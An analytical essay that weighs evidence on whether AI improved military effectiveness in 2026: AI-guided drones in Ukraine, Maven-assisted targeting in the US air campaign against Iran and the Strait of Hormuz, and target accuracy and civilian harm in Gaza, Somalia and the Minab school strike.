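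A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that AI has changed the ground war, and the best argument for that doubt is arithmetic. Suppose no drones had AI in January 2026. If AI doubles a drone's chance of hitting, putting it on every drone would only double the hits from the same number of drones, but the ministry reported almost 2.5 times as many in October. The rest must have come from more drones or more complete reporting. If AI makes a drone five times as likely to hit, which is near the top of the available estimates, it could explain the whole increase by itself, but only if about 37 percent of all drones had it by October, and nobody has published that share.

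The sceptic's argument is weaker for strikes behind the front. A drone flying 100 kilometres to a road is likely to meet jamming on the way, and losing the link there is far more serious than losing it over a trench. AI guidance may do more than modestly improve the hit rate of such strikes, because it may make them possible at a price Ukraine can afford. Most strikes by the Hornet, Ukraine's best-documented weapon of this kind, reportedly rely on AI guidance. Russia can make fewer attacks when its trucks don't arrive, so a few thousand guided drones on the right roads could matter more than several hundred thousand ordinary ones at the front.

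The timing supports only part of that argument. Russia's advance had already fallen by more than half between the end of 2025 and the first three months of 2026, and reports of AI-guided drones hitting Russian convoys in large numbers date only from that spring. The advance then fell much further, to 27 square kilometres in July. AI-guided strikes on supply roads may help explain why Russia couldn't recover its pace in the summer, but they came too late to explain the initial slowdown.

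## Did AI-assisted targeting make the 2026 air war against Iran more effective?

In Ukraine, AI mostly steers drones, but against Iran the United States used it in headquarters to sort intelligence and match targets with weapons. The American air force already had accurate bombs. The software probably let small staffs prepare far more strikes, and it may have saved aircraft. But planning speed doesn't seem to have determined how fast the United States bombed, and the bombing didn't achieve most of what the American government wanted. In early December 2026, eight months after the main air campaign ended, Iran was still attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

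### How headquarters used Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in 2017, that develops models to recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is a product that shows staff the models' detections alongside other intelligence and ranks the weapons that could strike each target. Industry sources told CSIS that the version at US Central Command (CENTCOM) now draws on significantly more than the 179 data sources it had in 2024.

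Feldstein (2026), a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* that before Maven, officers logged targets in Excel, presented them in PowerPoint and wrote up their reasons in Word. In the Iran war, according to Feldstein, Maven also produced coordinates and drafted legal justifications before a commander gave final approval.

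The language model inside Maven lets staff ask for a list of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare. These updates could keep the Iran campaign from running out of targets.

Staff certainly used Maven. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*'Insatiable appetite' for AI*) that its classified use rose 89 percent and its unclassified use 38 percent from one month to the next during the campaign. Peak daily use of the language models grew about 45-fold and at one point reached some 20 billion tokens, the small chunks of text the models read and write. The Pentagon declined to give examples from Iran of what this use produced. Token counts are a poor guide to results, since an analyst who has to ask the same question five times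 uses five times as many tokens.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The comparison between a staff of about 20 and a 2003 Iraq war cell of more than 2,000 comes from an assessment of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. The 2003 cell handled time-critical targets, which may move or disappear if an attack takes too long. The exercises therefore tested how quickly and smoothly a team could process targets.

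The exercises didn't measure whether the targets were worth hitting. The two staff numbers may not be comparable. The assessment counted the people inside the corps' cell but described the 2003 cell as having "benefitted from" 2,000 people, which might include people who supported it from elsewhere. The count of 20 also leaves out the engineers who build and maintain Maven. Even if the staff saving was twentyfold instead of a hundredfold, it would be very large.

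Retellings have exaggerated the comparison between Maven and targeting in the 2003 war. Feldstein writes that the Pentagon needed 2,000 people to generate about 20,000 strikes in that war, and that 20 soldiers using Maven could handle the same volume of work by 2020. But no cell of 20 had planned 20,000 real strikes, and the assessment CSIS quotes concerns later exercises.

In 2024 the Pentagon set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, or one every 72 seconds. The two figures are consistent if 20 people share the work and each takes 72 seconds per decision. A headquarters working at that speed would need about an hour to approve the targets for the heaviest day of bombing in Iran.

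### The pace of the bombing

During Operation Epic Fury, the Pentagon's name for the campaign, the US military published running totals of the targets it had struck. The increase from one total to the next gives a rough daily pace.

| Time since the war began | Total targets struck | Pace since the previous total, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 72 hours | More than 1,700 | 350 |
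| 100 hours | Nearly 2,000 | 260 |
| 10 days | More than 5,000 | 510 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 330 |
| 29 days (28 March) | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 33 days (1 April) | More than 12,300 | 320 |
| 38 days (6 April) | More than 13,000 | 140 |

Defense One (2026) reported the first-day total and the aircraft involved, including B-2 bombers and stealth fighters. Two other early totals come from Phillips's *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (2026) and Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*. The ten-day figure comes from Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The rest come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026), Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights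 in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026), and CENTCOM's sheet of 6 April.

CENTCOM rounds its totals, so small differences in the last column mean little, but the large ones are clear. After the first day the pace dropped by roughly two-thirds, recovered to around 500 a day in the following week, and then stayed a little above 300 until the last few days. It averaged about 340 a day over the 38 days. A claim about the first 24 hours therefore describes the fastest day of the campaign, when the pace was about three times the average.

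### What limited the pace

Speeding up one step of a process can't make the whole process faster than its slowest step. Suppose planners can prepare 300 targets a day and the available aircraft can hit 400. The air force then hits 300 a day. If software makes planning ten times faster, planners can prepare 3,000 targets a day, but the aircraft can still hit only 400. The number of targets hit rises by a third, and doubling the speed of planning would have the same effect.

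If planners spent the months before the war building a list of 2,000 targets, aircraft don't have to wait for them to pick targets on the first day. The number of strikes depends on how many ships, bombers and missiles are in range with weapons loaded, so the speed of planning that day is irrelevant.

Epic Fury began with strikes planned well in advance. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the operation the culmination of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against its targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. The first day is therefore a particularly poor test of how much Maven speeds up wartime planning. Maven may have helped build the target list during those months, but no public account of the campaign compares that work with and without it.

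Aircraft and weapons also seem to have limited the pace of strikes in the following weeks. CENTCOM counted more than 11,000 targets and more than 11,000 combat flights by 28 March, and 12,300 targets and 13,000 flights four days later. In the first days, it reported nearly 2,000 targets and more than 2,000 munitions, according to RedState's *CENTCOM* (2026). Each target took roughly one flight and one munition, though some strikes came from ships and ground launchers, and some flights may have carried no bombs. To hit twice as many targets, the United States would have needed about twice as many flights.

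This ratio can't settle the question by itself, because commanders who had run out of targets would also have sent fewer aircraft. Better evidence came out in July, when CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that 20 percent of the targets the military had designated for Epic Fury remained unstruck, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). If these are the same kind of targets as the 13,000, the full list had about 16,000 and some 3,000 were left. That is more than a week of strikes at the campaign's average pace, yet in its last five days the bombing slowed to about 140 targets a day. A lack of listed targets can't explain that slowdown. Tired crews, dwindling munitions or the approaching ceasefire are more likely reasons.

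Munitions were becoming scarce. Feldstein reported in May that American forces had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and used about half their stock of extended-range stealth cruise missiles. According to Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026), the Pentagon was describing the campaign as "on hold" by late July amid concern about these stocks and the Patriot and THAAD interceptors that protect bases, and rebuilding them could take four years. When the stock of missiles is fixed, faster planning uses it up sooner without increasing the total number of strikes.

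There is a good argument that AI sustained the pace of strikes even though it didn't raise it. On 11 March, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target", according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*. American forces had hit about 5,500 targets by then and went on to hit some 7,500 more. Trump may have been wrong, but the list may also have kept growing because staff using Maven could find new targets as fast as aircraft hit the old ones. Without the software, the prepared list might have run out in the second or third week. The later targets were probably worth less, however. Feldstein writes that planners had largely exhausted Iran's high-value targets by the ceasefire.

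Speed matters most for targets that move. A factory will still be there two days later, but a mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes of firing. Shortening the search from an hour to five minutes might turn a certain miss into a hit, even if the number of daily strikes stayed the same. CENTCOM's totals count launchers and buildings together, so they don't show how much Maven helped against launchers, where it is most likely to have made a difference.

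### Was it ten times what was possible before?

CSIS described the first day's 1,000 targets as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, but gave no source. The claim probably comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Feldstein quotes her as writing that the United States went from hitting "under a hundred targets a day" to a thousand, and that language models had raised the number to 5,000.

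The 5,000 figure can't be a count of actual strikes, because American forces needed about ten days to hit their first 5,000 targets in Iran and never hit more than about 1,000 in a day. It could be the number of targets that staff can process, which would support the view that planners could work through targets much faster than aircraft could strike them.

The figure of under a hundred a day fits badly with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the Americans carried out about 20,000 strikes in that war, as Feldstein says, they averaged about 480 a day over the six weeks before President Bush declared major combat over. If all the strikes came in the roughly three weeks before Baghdad fell, the average was nearly 1,000 a day.

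Strikes and targets are different units, since several bombs may hit one target. The two figures would agree only if each target in 2003 took about five strikes, even at the slower pace. That is possible if a "target" in 2003 meant a whole airfield or headquarters. But in 2026 CENTCOM reported about one munition per target, and the targets included individual launchers, radar arrays and bunkers, according to Gulf News, so an airbase with ten of these could count as ten targets. The 2026 figure for targets is therefore more comparable to the 2003 figure for strikes.

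| Campaign | What is counted | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq 2003 | About 20,000 strikes over three to six weeks | 480–1,000 |
| Iran 2026, first day | More than 1,000 targets | More than 1,000 |
| Iran 2026, whole campaign | More than 13,000 targets over 38 days | 340 |

On this comparison, the pace on the first day of the Iran war was at most about twice the 2003 average, and the average pace in Iran was slower than in 2003. The first row is approximate, and it compares an opening day with an average day, which makes the Iran campaign look faster because opening days are usually heavy.

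The comparison with 1991 has to use flights. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 100,000 sorties during the 43 days of the Gulf War, or about 2,300 a day, while CENTCOM reported 13,000 combat flights in about 33 days over Iran, or about 390 a day. The two counts may not cover the same support aircraft, but that can't explain the whole gap. The 1991 coalition was a much bigger force that dropped mostly unguided bombs, so it often needed several aircraft to be confident of hitting one target. The Americans hit roughly one target per flight in Iran, a much better rate, mostly because of satellite- and laser-guided bombs, which became standard long before Maven.

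This evidence doesn't show that Maven made the Americans slower, because they had fewer aircraft over Iran than in either Iraq war and no ground offensive driving enemy troops into the open. A tenfold gain may also be accurate for one planner's daily output. But the claim compares the bombing itself with past wars, and the evidence is against that. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the Scarlet Dragon result, in which a team using Maven matched the 2003 cell but didn't outperform it.

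### What the bombing destroyed, and what Iran kept

The physical damage was severe. According to Klare, the White House's count of 8 April included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 parts of Iran's industrial base. CENTCOM counted more than 155 vessels damaged or destroyed. Feldstein reports that most of Iran's senior leaders were dead and at least 1,700 people had been killed, and puts the economic damage at $270 billion, or 57 percent of the country's annual output.

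Iran's attacks also declined sharply. On 10 March, Caine said that ballistic missile attacks had fallen by 90 percent and drone attacks by 83 percent since the start of the operation. This is the best evidence that the early strikes had an effect on the enemy, in the U.S. Air Force's sense, beyond the number of bombs dropped. A tool like Maven should also be good at finding launchers quickly.

Iran's launch rate fell less sharply when measured over the whole campaign. By Feldstein's count, Iran fired about 500 ballistic missiles and more than 2,000 drones in the first week, and more than 1,300 missiles and 4,400 drones by the ceasefire. Missile launches therefore averaged about 70 a day in the first week and 25 a day afterwards, a fall of about two-thirds. Drone launches fell by about three-quarters. Scharre's total of more than 2,200 missiles would make the fall in missile launches only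 about a quarter, though he may be counting more than ballistic missiles. Some of the decline may have come from Iran saving missiles for a longer war.

Fewer Iranian launches didn't always mean less damage, because Iran's drones became more accurate, probably with Russian help in choosing targets. Iranian strikes damaged or destroyed at least 228 military structures or pieces of equipment in the region, including a $540 million E-3 radar plane on the ground in Saudi Arabia and a $300 million radar in Jordan that guides missile interceptors.

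By May, according to intelligence reports that Feldstein cites, Iran had regained the use of most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of the 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's count of targets struck doesn't fall when engineers clear a blocked tunnel or repair a launch site, so it can reach a record even as Iran recovers much of what it lost.

Judged by the aims Pete Hegseth set out on 2 March, the campaign came closest to success against the Iranian navy and did much worse against Iran's missiles. Hegseth also said Iran's nuclear programme must never produce a weapon, but there was still no deal on it in early May, according to The Week's *Trump searches for an exit ramp in Iran*. In late July the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan were still possible targets if the strikes resumed.

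American officials nevertheless declared success. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in May that Epic Fury was over and had met its objectives. A month later, Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded that the United States hadn't achieved any of them. The two verdicts partly reflect different aims. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Cooper said his forces had met their military objectives in under 40 days by "degrading" Iran's ability to threaten the region. Any heavy bombing would degrade that ability to some extent, so this aim is easier to meet than Hegseth's, which was to destroy the missiles and the factories that make them.

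### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran's most effective response was to close the strait with mines, drones, small boats and anti-ship missiles. Before the war, more than 130 ships a day had passed through it. The United States responded with a naval blockade of Iran from 13 April. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war, according to the Hoover Institution's *Why the Iran War Failed* (2026), but the ceasefire collapsed and the blockade resumed on 13 July.

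In July, American forces bombed targets around the strait for two weeks. After nearly five months of war, they had current intelligence and the same software, and they were attacking a small stretch of coast. Cooper reported that the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and had hit most of the designated targets. He saw no point in continuing them unless Trump returned to major combat operations, and on 24 July Trump ordered a pause. Axios' sources described the pause as an acknowledgement of the limits of air power.

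Some later accounts exaggerate this report. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Cooper was referring to the targets for the two-week campaign around the strait, and he said in the same advice that a fifth of Epic Fury's list remained. The United States could have found more targets, but Cooper judged that bombing more of the same kind wouldn't help.

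The July gains didn't last. An average of about 12 ships a day crossed the strait in the first half of August, excluding vessels that sailed with their tracking switched off, according to MarineLink's *Hormuz Traffic Dwindles As US Threatens Economic Pressure* (2026). A British naval reporting centre recorded 31 attacks on shipping in and around the strait in October, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). It had recorded 53 from March to September, so the October count was about four times the earlier monthly average. The increase may partly reflect heavier traffic, as the United States was helping ships through.

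Iran has not stopped Gulf oil exports. Khatib (2026) reports in *Tanker attacks spread inside Gulf as Hormuz traffic hits 2-month low* that Gulf producers were exporting almost as much crude oil in October as before the war by moving it around the strait. Smaller tankers also cross the strait with their tracking off and transfer their cargo to larger ones on the far side. Iran then increased its attacks to make these crossings too dangerous, which one analyst described to ABC News as a cycle of adaptation and counter-adaptation.

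On 4 December, the US military said that it had guided more than 4,000 commercial vessels carrying 2 billion barrels of crude out of the Gulf in recent months, and that its blockade had turned away 163 ships. It had destroyed two Iranian mine-laying drones within a week. Iran's top security official called his country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume strikes, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

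### The case that AI helped

Cooper and Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, argue that AI lets commanders make better decisions faster. In May, Stanley said the campaign had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That total doesn't show how many of the targets Maven's models found, how many were already on lists, or what would have happened without the software. The campaign also used other programs, including Lattice, a system from the American defence company Anduril that combined sensor data. Even a clear gain from software therefore wouldn't all be due to Maven.

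The most convincing example of AI helping is the delivery of threat warnings to aircrews, which has little to do with bombing. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get a warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 500 km/h covers 170 to 250 kilometres in 20 to 30 minutes, so the old warnings could arrive after it had flown past the danger. In three seconds it covers about 400 metres. The whole process got faster because AI replaced the slow step.

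It is harder to tell whether this reduced losses. Iran still shot down two dozen MQ-9 Reaper drones, worth more than $700 million, and faster warnings don't help a plane parked on a runway. The obvious test would be to compare losses per thousand flights with and without the new warnings, over similar air defences. Even without that comparison, Conley's claim is more persuasive than most, because he named a task and gave the time it took before and after.

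Saving staff would also be an advantage, even in a campaign that hit no more targets than an older headquarters could have managed. If a few dozen people can do the work of several hundred, a military can run more headquarters or spread its planners out so that one missile can't kill them all.

### AI, air power or aims?

Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and they don't address whether more strikes bring victory. Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (August 2026), blames an older idea. He argues that air forces have hoped for a century to win wars by bombing an enemy's homeland and have rarely managed it. He cites Korea, which ended in a draw, and North Vietnam, on which the United States dropped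 more bombs than it had on Nazi Germany. He concedes that bombing Serbia in 1999 helped persuade Slobodan Milosevic to withdraw from Kosovo.

Arquilla understates what air power did in Iraq. He writes that bombing Iraqi cities and infrastructure did little for the ground forces in 1991 and 2003, but Biddle's simulation of 73 Easting suggests that American losses would have been much higher without control of the air. Iraq still fits Arquilla's broader argument, since bombing helped there because an army was attacking at the same time. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban stayed in power through several weeks of bombing, until American aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground. Epic Fury was an air and missile campaign with no army advancing behind it.

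O'Connor reports that, according to former officials, the AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do. There were serious errors, including the strike on a school in Minab on the first day, but they don't explain why Iran could still close the strait. A better version of Maven might have helped to strike the remaining 3,000 targets before the ceasefire, if the munitions had lasted, but Iran would still have had mines, small boats and drones, which are cheap and easy to hide or replace. Without Maven, American planners would probably have needed more people or more weeks to hit many of the same fixed sites. It is hard to see how the strait would have stayed open in either case.

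The aims were the bigger problem. Aircraft largely sank Iran's navy, but they couldn't make the country accept terms or guarantee that it would never build a nuclear weapon, which depends on what its government decides to do afterwards. The strait was open when the war began, so reopening it wasn't among Hegseth's original aims, but the war made it the most important issue. Michael McFaul of the Hoover Institution called both the war and the June deal blunders of American foreign policy, and no targeting software could have prevented the failure he described.

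AI could still be partly to blame if the prospect of 1,000 strikes a day persuaded American leaders that the war would be short. Feldstein says they were surprised when speed didn't bring victory, which suggests they had expected it to. But none of the public accounts shows that Trump or Hegseth went to war because of what Maven could do, and earlier governments made the same mistake in Korea and Vietnam without AI. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, also concludes that AI helped with operations but not with strategy (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*).

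The war isn't over, so the verdict on whether it achieved its aims could change. Trump now says the blockade is beating Iran "without even using major force", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. If Iran eventually gives in because it can't sell its oil, the main cause will be the naval blockade, which works over months and depends very little on how fast a headquarters can choose targets.

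## Does AI choose the right targets?

In the war against Iran, Maven let a small staff process targets faster than aircraft could hit them. That speed helps much less if many of the targets are wrong. A strike on the wrong building kills people who posed no threat and wastes a missile, which matters when missiles are scarce. It can also reduce support for the attacking government at home and abroad, or bring the enemy new recruits. Accuracy is therefore part of military effectiveness as well as a legal and moral duty.

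There is little public evidence that AI has made armies better at choosing targets. In the best-documented cases, much of the harm seems to have come from old information, permissive rules and hurried checking, which all predate AI. But software that finds targets quickly can let an army repeat those mistakes more often.

### What accuracy figures measure

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Project Maven's software picked out a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, who was in the vehicle, told NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US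 military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but it couldn't tell whether the men inside were fighters or farm workers. If Barakat's account is accurate, the mistake was a person's judgment about what the vehicle meant.

Published accuracy figures for Maven mostly measure whether it labels objects correctly. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 put its accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The first models were worse. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which draws on the full Intercept article, cites Katrina Manson's book for accuracy under 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and at times under 10 percent. Today's models are probably better than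 both the first models and those from 2024.

When software identifies targets with 60 percent accuracy, fewer than 40 percent of strikes may hit the wrong thing, because people review the labels. Suppose the software labels 1,000 objects as missile launchers and is right about 600 of them. If an analyst judges 84 percent of each group correctly, she approves 504 real launchers and 64 false ones, so about 11 percent of the approved list is wrong. If she approves everything, 40 percent of the list is wrong.

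This calculation assumes that the analyst judges independently of the software. If she relies on the same blurred picture or out-of-date record, she will often make the same mistake, and her review will add much less protection. How people check the software's suggestions can therefore matter more than a few percentage points of accuracy in the software.

### Gaza

Israel used AI to choose targets on a large scale in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Most public information about this comes from two investigations by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, based on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The first, in November 2023, described the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to strike. The second, in April 2024, described Lavender, which marks people. Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone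 in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on traits that known militants shared, such as belonging to certain chat groups or often changing phones.

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that it had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 in a day. That is a 730-fold increase, but the number of targets hit per day only roughly quadrupled between the 2014 and 2023 wars. By the Israeli military's count, it hit 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day. In 2014 it hit between 5,000 and just over 6,000 in 51 days, or 100 to 120 a day. Some of the increase must reflect a larger war with more bombs. The military also clearly had other ways to find targets in 2014 than a process that produced 50 a year, since it hit at least 5,000 in seven weeks.

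Lavender had at one stage marked up to 37,000 people. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian casualties, gives the same figure in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, the military approved wide use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that 90 percent were linked to Hamas.

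If 10 percent of the names on a list of 37,000 are wrong, 3,700 people shouldn't be on it. This estimates how many people Lavender wrongly marked, not how many Israel wrongly killed, because Israel didn't strike everyone on the list. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from a sample. If the sample had 300 names, the true error rate could easily have been from about 7 to 13 percent, or between 2,400 and 5,000 people.

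Lavender could make 3,700 errors and still be right about nearly everybody. Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so that many errors would mean it wrongly marked only about one in 600 of those who weren't militants. That false alarm rate would be excellent for a screening test in many settings, but Lavender reportedly scored almost the whole population, so the false alarms still added up to thousands of people.

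The 90 percent figure may also be too high. It implies about 33,300 correct names, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 fighters before the war. Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, which would account for some of the difference. Even so, Lavender would have had to find nearly every fighter in Gaza. More likely, the list included people with looser ties to Hamas. Officers told +972 that the software sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who had a militant's name or old phone. Reviewers checking a sample for links to Hamas might have counted some of these people as correct.

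The army had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists, so it had enough people to check the names more carefully. At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending an hour on each name would have taken about 220 officers a month.

More civilians may have died because of the rules on acceptable harm than because of Lavender's mistakes. Officers told +972 that, in the early weeks, commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant, and that the army often bombed such men at home. With an error rate of 10 percent, one man in ten strikes would be wrongly chosen. An allowance of 15 would permit 150 civilian deaths in those strikes, even if all ten men were militants. Lavender didn't set that allowance, but its list of 37,000 names gave the army many more targets to apply it to.

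The Israeli military disputes much of this, saying it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it had approved for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are detailed and agree with one another on the main points, but the officers are anonymous, and the military hasn't released the records that could show how long reviews took.

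This targeting didn't destroy Hamas as a fighting force. In January 2025, after 15 months of war, US secretary of state Antony Blinken said Hamas had recruited almost as many militants as it had lost. Reuters reported US intelligence estimates that it had gained 10,000 to 15,000 fighters and lost a similar number. Many of the recruits were young and untrained, and Israel had killed most of the group's senior commanders, so Hamas was much weaker than its numbers suggest. But finding fighters faster with AI can't win a war of attrition if the enemy replaces its losses almost as fast as it suffers them. Strikes on family homes may have helped Hamas recruit, though the estimates don't show why people joined.

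### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia provides a more direct comparison. American forces had fought the Islamist group al-Shabab there for more than a decade with raids and drone strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the article in The Intercept, reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. Airwars compared its records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after.

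| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Of the 54 additional civilian deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from more deaths per strike. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, but the minimum count was 79.

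The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weaker. The share rose from one in seven of the earlier strikes (about nine) to one in five of the later ones (about 31). If the underlying risk hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is much too big to be chance, and a tool for finding targets faster would be expected to produce more strikes. Shabibi cautiously concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

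Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the rise, because other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths without new software. The two years before Maven weren't a stable baseline, because President Obama had already widened the authority for strikes in 2016 to protect American and African troops, according to The War Horse.

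The result also depends on the years chosen. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives Airwars' totals for a longer period. Under Trump, 276 strikes and ground operations killed at least 134 civilians, or 0.49 per operation. Under Bush and Obama, 67 killed at least 59, or 0.88 per operation. By this measure, operations became less deadly for civilians. These totals are a good reason not to put much weight on the rise from 0.39 to 0.52, but they are no better as a test of Maven, because Trump's first year came almost entirely before Maven arrived and the upper estimate for the Bush and Obama years is 157 deaths.

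Even the number of deaths is in dispute. The Intercept (2020) reported that in 2020 the US military accepted only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes in Somalia, a woman and a child who died in April 2018. The military's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging at least 18 civilians killed or wounded. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from strikes that the United States declared or probably carried out, but Airwars' count in the Maven comparison has a minimum of 104 for just four years. The comparison covers alleged strikes, so it probably includes some that the other estimate leaves out.

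A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. Even asking about a single strike may not produce an answer. On 2 February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that computer vision had helped find them. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a letter of condolence.

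Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they don't examine the technology used to choose targets. If the military doesn't record where it uses AI, it can't know whether AI makes its strikes more or less accurate.

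### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war against Iran, 28 February 2026, the United States hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with Tomahawk cruise missiles. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The school building used to be inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016.

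The death toll varies by source. In March, WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, Livingstone at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. Some of the disagreement may arise because 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children. In September, a Bloomberg investigation put the total at more than 150, including 123 children. Even the lowest of these counts makes the strike one of the deadliest American mistakes in decades.

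President Trump initially blamed Iran. But by 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that the United States was responsible and that CENTCOM had used coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Military planners believed the site was still part of the naval base.

Later reports help explain why nobody corrected the mistake. Years before the strike, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note about them, but the people choosing targets missed it because their systems weren't connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development software also carried more recent alerts to re-check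 old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg added excessive trust in AI to the list of causes, reporting that an internal Pentagon investigation blamed it along with old intelligence and late updates of satellite images. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staffing cuts, including at the office that works to protect civilians. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, which is one of several causes in these findings.

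AI probably didn't mislabel a picture of the school as a naval building, since no public account describes such an error. The wrong information also probably predates Maven, which began in 2017, because the wall was there by 2016. Armies have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had relied on maps that didn't show where the embassy was.

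The evidence that checking failed is much stronger. Brian Hudson points out in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that the school had a public website with photographs of its pupils and was visible in satellite images. Commanders had prepared the opening strikes over months, so they weren't rushing to hit a moving target. If CNN's sources are right, the software warned users that the information needed checking.

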